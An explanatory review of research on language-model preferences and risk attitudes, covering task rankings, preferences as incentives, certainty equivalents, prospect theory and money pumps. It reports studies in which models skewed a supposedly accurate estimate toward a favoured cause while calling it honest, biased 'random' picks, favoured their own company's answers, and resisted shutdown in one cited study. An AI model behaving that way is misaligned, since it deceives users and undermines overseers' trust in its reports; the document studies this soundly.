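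The remaining experiment used realistic work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest, while real estate, retail and finance ranked near the bottom. Models' rankings of work sectors were less alike than their rankings of Quora question categories, with a median rank correlation between two models of 0.53 compared with 0.79.

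More capable models also chose more consistently. On Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. When the researchers excluded models with strong position biases, it weakened to −0.60 for Quora and was −0.25, and not significant, for occupational tasks. They prefer the full results because a model that chooses in cycles is inconsistent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for judging how predictable a model's choices are, but the weaker figures are more relevant to whether capable models have more orderly preferences about work. The researchers also calculated the strength of preferences after removing the position effect, and it rose with capability in both experiments.

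Anthropic has published similar tests in the system cards, or release reports, for several Claude models. Wang and colleagues note that these tests cover only Claude models and five properties of a task (harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency). *Do LLMs have stable preferences* explains that the Claude 4 system card includes an option to opt out and sets its score at zero. This is useful because paired comparisons of tasks show only which task a model prefers. With the opt-out included, a negative score means that the model would more often do nothing than do the task.

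### Is the task a real stake?

Wang and colleagues compare their design to experiments in which people receive what they choose. Someone who says she prefers a mug to a pen takes the mug home, so a careless or dishonest answer could leave her with the item she likes less. They argue that the task itself gives a model's choice a similar consequence.

Requiring a model to do the task it picks gives it a reason to choose carefully only if it makes a difference to the model which task it does. A person who picks 160 Roman numerals over 80 loses part of an afternoon. It isn't clear that a model loses anything unless it already has preferences about tasks, which are what the experiment is meant to detect.

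Requiring the model to do the work it picked still has some value, because it shows that the model will go on to do it, at least for as long as the researchers let it run. They stopped the occupational tasks after 300 tokens, without telling the models. A direct check would be to ask for the same choices without requiring any work. If the answers stayed the same, the supposed stake of having to do the work would not be affecting them.

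Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another and take no position on whether models experience anything. On that definition, their results count as preferences even if the model experiences nothing. But the definition also makes it less clear that the results will carry over to settings where the model isn't choosing between tasks.

### Preferences that training doesn't obviously explain

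Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, and they seem to have had no reason to train models to dislike real estate.

This is weak evidence, because an explanation can exist without being obvious. For example, a model rewarded in training for correct work might choose shorter lists only when the work is tedious, because longer lists are more likely to contain an error. If it gets each item right 99.5% of the time, it will complete a list of 80 without an error 67% of the time and a list of 160 only 45% of the time. Joke acronyms have no wrong answers, so the model would not have this reason to choose a shorter list of them. More capable models should make fewer errors, which counts against this explanation, although they may also be better at anticipating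 the errors they do make.

Real-estate tasks may also depend more on local rules or on files the model could not yet see. The researchers acknowledge that such hidden features could explain their results. They also couldn't test when any of the preferences appeared, because they had no access to the base models, the versions that exist before a developer trains them to be assistants.

### Offering preferred outcomes as rewards

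If a ranking describes what a model's behaviour aims at, a highly ranked outcome should work as an incentive. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. The models first answered paired questions about four subjects: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and enacting political policies. This gave 28 fitted rankings, which predicted held-out answers with 94.4% average accuracy.

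Part of that accuracy is easy to achieve. All the outcomes except the policies varied in how many people or animals would be saved, and the models almost always preferred to save more members of the same group. Accuracy was highest for religions, where the numbers went up to 1,000, and lowest for policies, which had no numbers.

The researchers then told each model that it was entering a writing competition, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if judges chose its work as the best. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. The models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. A panel of three language models compared each pair of texts without knowing which outcome went with which text.

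A null result would mean little if the models couldn't write any better, or if the judges couldn't tell. Zhou and Ackerman had found that urging models to try harder did not improve their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, so they chose writing tasks where it did. They also varied other parts of the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
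| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make the greatest possible effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

These figures leave out ties. For preferred outcomes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect is small. Preferred outcomes did not reliably help in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the instruction to make an effort reliably helped in 25 of them. The effort instruction easily beat the ordinary prompt, so the models were capable of writing better, but preferred outcomes did no better than the ordinary prompt. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

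Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably improve the predictions either. The 10% of comparisons with the largest gaps were a possible exception, with a win rate of 57.3%. Zhou and Ackerman attribute this to the policies, and think models wrote worse when success would fund a policy they ranked very low. Together with the result for harmful outcomes, this suggests that aversion can affect the quality of a model's work even where attraction doesn't.

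### Did the models believe the offer?

A reader of the study objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. If so, their disbelief would explain the null result. Similarly, a person who would work hard to save 1,000 lives won't necessarily work harder on a translation because a stranger says 1,000 lives depend on it.

The researchers replied that harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the models' behaviour. They also had other language models read the models' written reasoning, and these found signs of belief much more often than signs of suspicion.

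The first reply shows that the models took the outcome into account, but not that they believed it was real. Developers train models to hold back when a request mentions something dangerous, and that habit could apply whether or not the danger is real. The evidence from the models' reasoning is more direct, but most of the experiment ran with reasoning turned off. Zhou and Ackerman also had no human comparison group, so we don't know how much better people would write under the same conditions.

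Their conclusion that seemingly misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern" is reasonable if it means that a ranking alone doesn't show that a model will work towards anything. Such rankings may still affect behaviour.

### Advice, refusals and choices that should be random

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that LLMs' preferences predicted some behaviour very well. They measured how five unnamed models ranked 72 possible donation recipients, then observed the models' behaviour in separate conversations.

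When a user asked which of two recipients to give to, the models' advice closely followed their rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When a user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. Models also refused to give advice more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low. These questions are fairly similar to the original ones, though. One habit of answering could produce the same results for "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" The prompt about choosing between two recipients also said that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

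The rankings predicted much less about how well models performed tasks. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked the recipient highly, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. Even for the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between its most and least preferred recipients. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks with tools, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

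Preferences can also influence answers that have nothing to do with advice. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to rate 100 leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. The correlation fell only to 0.53 when the model had a tool that returned the current time to a fraction of a second, which it could have used as a source of random numbers. The model often looked at the time before making up a rule for interpreting it. With a tool that simulated a coin flip, which leaves less room for interpretation, the correlation fell to 0.14.

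Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at their highest reasoning setting. The ratings from models that showed the bias may partly reflect what they expected the user to enjoy. Betley and colleagues asked the models about that separately and found that the models' own preferences usually explained their picks better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule out the influence of the user's expected enjoyment.

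They also found that models would change an answer to bring about a better outcome. In one test, a user asked for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause, depending on whether the estimate passed a threshold. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold helped the good cause.

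These results seem to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's, perhaps because the tasks give the model different degrees of control over the outcome. In the giraffe bet, the model's answer decides where the money goes, so the model can secure the better outcome by changing a number. In the writing competition, a better essay only improves the chance of winning. In an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which fits this explanation. But the bet also contrasted good causes with bad ones, while most of the competition's outcomes were good, and neither study separates the effects of these two differences.

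### Telling a motive from a misunderstanding

When a model does something its user didn't want, it may be pursuing another aim, or it may have misunderstood the request. Researchers can often tell which by changing the instructions. If the model misunderstood, a clearer instruction should stop the behaviour, so misunderstanding is a less likely explanation if the behaviour continues. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda used this approach in 2025 to study apparent resistance to being shut down, and found that it disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority.

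Clarifying an instruction to see whether a behaviour stops does not always show whether a model has a competing aim. The behaviour will stop even if the model has such an aim, provided the aim is weaker than its tendency to follow instructions. If the behaviour continues, the cause may be a habit, like favouring the first option, rather than a motive.

Betley and colleagues gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, a file of questions with four answers each and asked them to choose the best answers. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to different models. Both agents favoured answers labelled as coming from more capable models. They also showed a weaker preference for answers attributed to their own company's models, although for Codex this appeared in only one of the two sets of questions.

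The bias might come from a reasonable belief that the label is useful evidence of quality. The researchers therefore asked the agents how capable they thought each model was, and found that the ratings did not account for the preference between the two companies' models. They then told the agents to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment. This removed the bias in Claude Code, which suggests that it had not realised the user would object to its using the labels, or that its preference was weak. Codex remained biased. A stricter instruction to load only the questions and answers removed the bias in both agents, but this doesn't show what their motives were, because they could no longer see the labels.

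Investigators of a real incident often have to infer a motive from records of what happened. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR used OpenAI agents' actions, reasoning and communication to judge what had motivated them in one such incident.

A model's written reasoning is valuable evidence, but it can be misleading. In one run of the giraffe test, the good cause would receive the money if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. A summary of its reasoning shows the estimate falling from 54 million to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while the model repeatedly described its answers as honest. Slama and colleagues found a similar problem with the reasons models gave for refusing. On the reading questions, one model was more likely to say that it would not help a user cheat when the prize money would go to a recipient it ranked low. This pattern could not be seen in any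 single refusal and appeared only when the researchers compared refusals across recipients.

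## How language models' risky choices compare with expected value

Mikaelson and colleagues, at Rethink Priorities, used the certainty equivalent to compare how far the choices of current models from nine companies depart from expected value. They found that many newer models follow expected value almost exactly. Anthropic's Opus models are the clearest exception.

### From repeated choices to a certainty equivalent

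The basic question is a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, which varies from 5 to 15 tokens. The prompt asks the model which option is better for it, without telling it to collect as many tokens as possible.

The researchers then fit a curve to the answers:

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)),

where x is the sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the value of x at which the curve crosses 50%, which is −a/b. Suppose a model takes a sure 7 tokens 10% of the time, a sure 8 half the time and a sure 9 90% of the time. Its certainty equivalent is 8, so it will give up 2 tokens, or 20% of the gamble's expected value, to avoid the risk.

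The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, yet the paper describes a certainty equivalent of 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, probably because the sure amounts are whole numbers. A model that follows expected value will gamble when the sure amount is 9 or less and refuse when it is 11 or more. At 10 the options are tied. If the model always takes the sure 10, it switches between 9 and 10, so the fitted curve crosses 50% at about 9.5. If it always gambles on the tie, the curve crosses at about 10.5.

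Marks and Vollberg (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. Most of the nine models whose choices they analysed took the sure option when it had the same expected value as the risky one.

A result of 9.5 therefore doesn't prove that a model is exactly risk-neutral. A model that valued the gamble at 9.1 tokens would make the same choices, so the test can fail to detect a risk premium of up to 10%.

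### The trend across GPT models

Mikaelson and colleagues gave this question to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent was about 24% below the gamble's expected value, while GPT-5.6's was not detectably below it.

The smaller models approached risk neutrality less steadily. The smallest, nano, fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 at GPT-5.4, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

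Newer models also gave steadier answers. The researchers varied the order of the options, the answer format and whether the model saw all the sure amounts together. For four frontier models, they also rewrote the prompt in 37 ways, including as legal boilerplate and as a detective story, and tried 31 versions of an added sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday." After the researchers excluded the most extreme fifth of the rewordings, no change in wording or order moved the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6 by as much as a hundredth of a token.

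On the same measures, Claude Opus 5 moved by 0.95 tokens when the order changed and by about 0.9 when the wording changed. It was therefore the least stable of the four models, despite the slip in the paper's text. Elsewhere the paper describes the other three as nearly perfectly stable.

### Larger stakes

The results were different when the payoffs were in dollars. In another experiment, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value at $10 million. Over the same range, the share given up rose from about 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every amount.

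The prompt stated the expected value, so these departures can't come from failing to calculate it. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the frontier models may be copying people, who also tend to become more cautious as stakes rise, or that training may have made the models more cautious in such cases.

Diminishing value of money could also explain these choices, but not in the logarithmic form used in the coin-flip example. With logarithmic utility, a chooser would give up at most 13.4% of the expected value of these gambles, however little money it had, but Sonnet 5 gave up 24%. A 5% premium on the $10 gamble would also imply that the chooser had only about $15.

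### Choosing for a person or another AI

The researchers reused the 20-token gamble and told nine models whether the tokens would go to the model itself, to a human or to another AI. When choosing for someone else, the model had to estimate what the recipient would prefer.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
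| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Opus 5 were clearly more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves, by more than one token each. Llama's shift is harder to interpret, because its certainty equivalents of 10.44 for itself and 9.58 for a human are almost what we would see if it followed expected value in both cases but broke ties by gambling for itself and taking the sure 10 for a human.

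In a further version, the number of tokens determined how many processor cores an AI would receive, how strongly developers would steer its behaviour towards being helpful, or how much money a person would get. Most of the reliable changes were towards caution. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for itself fell by 0.51 tokens when processor cores were at stake and by 1.06 when steering was. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to any of these consequences. The researchers didn't try to convince the models that the payoffs were real, so the results show sensitivity to a described consequence.

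### Pension funds and AI autonomy

The most realistic questions present the same kind of gamble in thirteen short scenarios, six about human affairs and seven about AI systems. In one, the model manages a teachers' pension fund and chooses between an investment with a known annual return and one that is equally likely to return 12% or 2% a year for a decade. In another, an AI system chooses between a fixed level of autonomy and a gamble that lets it make either 80 or 10 of every 100 decisions without human review.

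Most models stayed close to expected value in most scenarios. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen scenarios. In one reply, it accepted a sure 14 unreviewed decisions per 100 instead of a gamble with an expected value of 45, and wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a sure 34 because the gamble's expected value of 45 was higher.

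Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are strikingly unmoved by legal and moral constraints and treat each scenario as a set of numbers. The replies about autonomy are a good example, since nothing in the prompt indicated that more autonomy was better. But none of the thirteen scenarios includes a legal or moral rule against taking the gamble. The models ignored considerations that a thoughtful person might raise, which is weaker evidence for the conclusion than breaking a rule in the prompt would be.

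The exception is the pension fund, where both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse and mentioned the teachers' retirement security in their replies. The researchers use 7%, the average of 12% and 2%, as the neutral point, but this ignores compounding. After ten years, $1 grows to $3.11 at 12% and $1.22 at 2%, for an average of $2.16. A sure fund would have to return 8% a year to match that. A manager who is neutral about annual returns is therefore risk-averse about the final balance.

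Opus 5 also gave different answers to the same question. With the sure fund at 5%, it chose the fund in one reply because the teachers could not absorb a bad decade. In another reply, it chose the gamble and called the safe choice "a false form of prudence".

### Why newer models are steadier

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they are more likely to calculate the expected value and act on it. Rewording a question may change a judgement, but it doesn't change the result of a calculation. In support of this, earlier GPT models came closer to neutrality when they explained their reasoning or saw all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

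The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. Two language models from other developers read the replies behind 13,538 choices that departed from expected value and behind a sample of choices that followed it.

Most of the older models could already calculate expected value, so in realistic scenarios the change was mostly in how models used it. Apart from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.6, every model stated an expected value in at least 93% of the cases where it chose against expected value, and the stated figure was rarely wrong. The older models more often let details of the scenario override the calculation. Among GPT replies that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

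The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its choice, but their other evidence depends less on that reasoning. They wrote scenarios in which a bad outcome would trigger a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Models departed from expected value in these scenarios, yet rewording the prompts moved their certainty equivalents by only 1% to 6% of the range between the gamble's outcomes. In scenarios where models were cautious without being given a particular reason to avoid a low outcome, rewording moved the certainty equivalents by 15% to 24%. A model can therefore choose consistently by following any clear rule, even one that departs from expected value, such as never risking the bridge's closure.

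The trend towards neutrality isn't universal either. GLM-5.2 and Llama 4 were more cautious than their predecessors when choosing between bare numbers.

### The refusals of Claude Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. It refused every time it was asked to choose tokens for itself, even if the tokens had no further use, and 69% of the time when asked to choose for a human. In the realistic scenarios, it refused 70% of questions about AI systems and 33% of questions about human affairs. Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 questions.

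The paper describes this as more extreme risk aversion, but a refusal isn't a choice of the sure amount. The refusals also depended heavily on wording. In the autonomy scenario, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. A dislike of risk wouldn't produce that difference. The refusals came from a safety filter, with no reasons attached, so the researchers couldn't investigate further.

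### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people depart from expected value. It replaces the amounts of money with a value function, and the probabilities with a weighting function. A common version of the value function is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

If α is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If λ is above 1, a loss matters more than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. A common weighting function is

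w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is below 1, the chooser gives too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Expected value is the special case in which α, λ and γ are all 1.

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people have an α of 0.88, a λ of 2.25 and, for gains, a γ of 0.61. With these figures, a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.42, and the 20-token gamble has a certainty equivalent of 7.5, very close to GPT-4.1's 7.57. A chooser with an α of 0.70 and no distortion of probabilities would have the same certainty equivalent, so the match doesn't show that GPT-4.1 weighs probabilities as people do.

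Marks and Vollberg fitted prospect theory to nine language models' choices between sure amounts and even-odds gambles over gains and losses of up to £12. A version of the theory fitted best for eight of the nine. None of the mathematical models of choice they tested fitted Llama 4 Maverick well. Five of the nine language models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower, so the fit of prospect theory doesn't show that language models choose as people do.

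Prospect theory can fit better than the risk-neutral model because of ties. The risk-neutral model predicts that a chooser will take a tied gamble half the time, so it fits badly if the chooser always declines. In a second experiment, about trading stocks, three sets of 1,350 choices followed expected value except that the models declined all 184 tied gambles, those whose possible gain equalled the possible loss. A λ slightly above 1 reproduces this pattern exactly.

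The nine models showed weak loss aversion, with estimates of λ ranging from 0.88 to 1.59. Ignoring probability weighting, the human figures imply that a person would need a possible gain of about £25 to accept an equal chance of losing £10. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 imply that about £10.50 would be enough.

The same models gave very different answers when Marks and Vollberg asked them to rate how each outcome would feel, one at a time. The ratings barely rose with the amount of money, and most models rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. When two of the models rated all the outcomes together, their ratings became nearly proportional to the amounts. The ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the amounts did, so a developer shouldn't rely on them to predict how a model will gamble.

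### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from whether the models can reason before they answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, all twelve models had to answer with a single token, and all were risk-averse. Ge and colleagues compared 20 models with a simulated chooser that always maximises expected value. Correlations with this chooser's choices were between 0.86 and 1 for frontier reasoning models and below 0.5 for frontier conversational models. Pairs of open models that differed in their training showed a similar pattern. For example, Qwen2.5-7B was much closer to expected value after training in mathematics than after training to follow instructions.

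A model can be risk-neutral without reasoning at the time of the choice, though. In their comparison of GPT generations, Mikaelson and colleagues allowed no reasoning outside the reply itself, and GPT-5.6 was still risk-neutral. Ge and colleagues found that models were usually closer to expected value when they had to justify a choice in one sentence than when they had to justify it mathematically. This counts against the idea that models follow expected value whenever the prompt encourages them to calculate.

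The way a study presents probabilities can also affect how closely models' choices follow expected value. Ge and colleagues stated the probabilities in some questions and in others showed a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. Conversational models moved much further from expected value when given only the outcomes, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little. The 360 human participants moved slightly towards expected value. But a short history can misrepresent the probabilities. In the researchers' example, an option with a 70% chance of $100 pays out in 15 of 20 past outcomes, so a model that averages the history correctly will value the option at $75 instead of $70.

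This study also used only three basic pairs of gambles, which seem especially likely to make people depart from expected value. The participants' choices correlated with the simulated chooser's at only 0.14. A model whose choices seem far from expected value on these gambles might seem much closer to it on the 20-token question.

Stakes and model generation explain more of the disagreement. GPT-5.6 Sol will appear risk-neutral in a study that uses small amounts and mildly risk-averse in one that uses millions of dollars. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, the models that followed expected value least closely included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, both much older than the models that Mikaelson and colleagues found to be risk-neutral.

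*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with the differences between scenarios, but it estimates how boldly each model acts at a given level of perceived risk. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone, assigned priorities to patients and chose investments. In each task, they first rated how risky the situation was and then picked one of five responses, from cautious to bold. This method distinguishes a model that rates the risk as low from one that rates it as high and acts boldly anyway, but it doesn't show whether either model's choices follow expected value.

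Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness across all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Across all six models, the drone ranking correlated with each of the other rankings at 0.33, which is not statistically significant. Behaviour could also change greatly between tasks without changing the ranking, for example if every model were much more cautious with patients than with drones.

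### What even odds leave out

Almost all the evidence for risk neutrality comes from gambles with a 50% chance of each outcome, which can't show how a model treats rare events. Consider a chooser with a γ of 0.61, as in the human estimates, but an α of 1.25. Its certainty equivalent for the 20-token gamble is 10, the same as the expected value, because its extra liking for large prizes cancels out the low weight it gives to a 50% chance. Yet it would treat a 1 in 1,000 chance as if it were about 1 in 70.

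The opposite error, ignoring small probabilities, would be more dangerous. Suppose an AI agent can save 10 tokens by skipping a safety check, but skipping it carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000 tokens. The expected loss is 100 tokens, so an agent that follows expected value will do the check, while one that ignores any probability below 1% will skip it. Both agents would give the same answers to every even-odds question in these studies.

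Learning from past outcomes makes the problem worse. An event with a 1% chance of happening each time will be missing from about 82% of histories of 20 outcomes and 37% of histories of 100. A model that perfectly weighs every outcome it has seen could still ignore a catastrophe because it is missing from that history.

Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that small chances of extreme outcomes matter especially for safety, and that their method could use other odds. In their experiment with dollar amounts, models that were nearly risk-neutral over $10 were not risk-neutral over $10 million. This suggests that researchers would need to vary the size of the loss as well as its probability.

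## When a departure from expected value is an error

Many current models follow expected value closely when the odds are even, while Claude Opus 5 often accepts a lower expected value to avoid risk. This difference doesn't show which models choose better, because expected value is a good norm only under some conditions.

### When expected value is a good benchmark

Suppose a system must choose a hundred times between a sure $40 and a new fair coin flip that pays $100 on heads. A system that always takes the sure sum ends up with $4,000. One that always flips averages $5,000 and ends up with more than $4,000 about 97% of the time, because it needs only 41 heads. An AI system that settles thousands of small insurance claims is in much the same position, and refusing every gamble would almost certainly cost its owner money.

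This argument holds only if the bets are small and independent, so that good and bad luck largely cancel out. A thousand copies of a model that all bet on the same flip will win or lose together. Each extra dollar must also be worth as much as the last, which is roughly true for a large company but not for someone who needs $40 for the last train home. Finally, the probabilities must be right. If heads comes up only 35% of the time, a hundred flips bring in $3,500 on average, and repeating the bet makes the loss more certain.

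Economists have also appealed to the long run to defend expected utility. Jacob Marschak did so in 1951, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maurice Allais rejected his argument. One weakness of the argument is that some choices come only once, and someone who loses their savings on a single bet can't count on later bets to make up the loss.

### When gains and losses compound

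Even repeated bets can go badly for most people who follow expected value. Suppose a fair coin flip raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. A player who starts with $100 will have $150 or $60 after one round. The average is $105, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is now $110.25, but three of the four results are losses.

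One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a 10% loss over two rounds, or about 5% a round, since the square root of 0.9 is 0.949. After 100 rounds, a few extremely lucky players pull average wealth up to about $13,150, but a player who gets 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. Only 14% of players end up with more than they started with, because that takes at least 56 heads.

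The problem comes from staking everything each round. If the player instead won $50 or lost $40 each round, and could borrow to cover a losing streak, 45 heads would be enough to make a profit, and the chance of getting at least that many is 86%. If the player staked only a quarter of their wealth each round, heads would multiply it by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, so one of each would produce a gain of about 1.3%. And if 10,000 players, each flipping their own coin, shared their money equally after every round, their wealth would grow by close to the expected 5% a round.

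This example doesn't show that maximising an expectation is irrational, though some people think it does. A chooser with logarithmic utility maximises expected utility by refusing to stake everything, because ln 1.5 + ln 0.6 is negative. A chooser that values every dollar equally accepts every round for a tiny chance of an enormous fortune, knowing that it will probably end up with almost nothing. That would be foolish for someone saving for retirement, but it is harder to criticise in someone who could do a thousand times as much good with a thousand times as much money, if such a person exists.

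The example gives people a reason to reject expected money as a norm when bets compound and extra money is worth less and less to them. It doesn't show that everyone should have logarithmic utility, and it doesn't help us choose between expected utility and its rivals.

### Money pumps

Expected utility allows for the diminishing value of money, but it still requires preferences to meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The usual defence of these conditions is that a chooser that violates them is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off, like the swaps of tea, coffee and juice.

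Amos Tversky's experiments from 1969 suggest how a real chooser might fall into one. He used five lottery tickets:

| Ticket | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky reported that many people preferred each ticket to the one below it, apparently because they noticed the larger prize but not the slightly smaller chance of winning. Yet they preferred E to A, where the difference in chances is obvious. (Researchers still disagree about how common such cycles are.)

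Suppose an AI system with these preferences holds ticket E and will pay one cent for any swap it likes. A trader can lead it from E to D, C, B and A, then back to E. The system now has the ticket it started with and is five cents poorer, and the trader can begin again. If the system wants money, this is an error by its own standards. The system ignores differences that are too small to matter in one trade but add up over four.

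### Will AI systems avoid exploitation?

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) rejects a money-pump argument that some researchers give for expecting advanced AI systems to be expected utility maximisers. According to this argument, developers will work hard to make these systems capable, and a capable system presumably won't let traders drain its money.

He points out that nobody has found a money pump that exploits violations of continuity, the condition that a chooser will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome in exchange for a better outcome. A system that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and still pay a penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.01% risk or any smaller risk. This isn't a certain loss, because the system gets a lower risk for its penny, though the payments may seem excessive.

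Bales also doubts that avoiding every money pump is worth the trouble. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. To run a money pump, someone must know about the cycle, want to exploit it and be able to supply the trades. That person could often use a simpler method, such as lying. The shopping agents that bought fake bargains, for example, would have been just as vulnerable with consistent preferences.

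Making a system consistent takes effort that developers could use to make it better at finance, which might protect its money more effectively. And when a system has to consider the world in detail, calculating which action maximises expected utility can take an impossible amount of computation.

Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation may push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, but probably not all the way. He expects the push to be strongest in situations that the systems encounter often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

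His comparison with company boards is only suggestive, as he says. Anyone can put thousands of questions to a public AI model and map its preferences far more thoroughly than a rival could map a board's. This makes money pumps a more realistic threat to an AI agent that can spend money than to a board. But the agent's developer might deal with this by limiting its spending, which would leave its preferences as inconsistent as before.

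### Giving more weight to the worse outcomes

Even a chooser that wants to avoid exploitation may have reasons to reject expected utility. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, defends a rule with three components: utilities, probabilities and an attitude to risk. To apply it, list a gamble's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. Let pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility is

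u(x₁) + r(p₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(pₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)).

The chooser starts with the utility of the worst outcome, its guaranteed minimum, and adds each possible improvement weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of that improvement and r rises from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², it is the squaring rule that values the coin flip for $100 at $25.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup, and the other wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory can explain both preferences only by assuming that each person values the second cup less than the first, while Buchak's rule can represent their different reasons.

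Buchak's rule also meets a basic requirement of sensible choice. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that, under the rule, improving any possible outcome of a gamble always makes the gamble better. The improvement just doesn't have to count in proportion to the outcome's probability.

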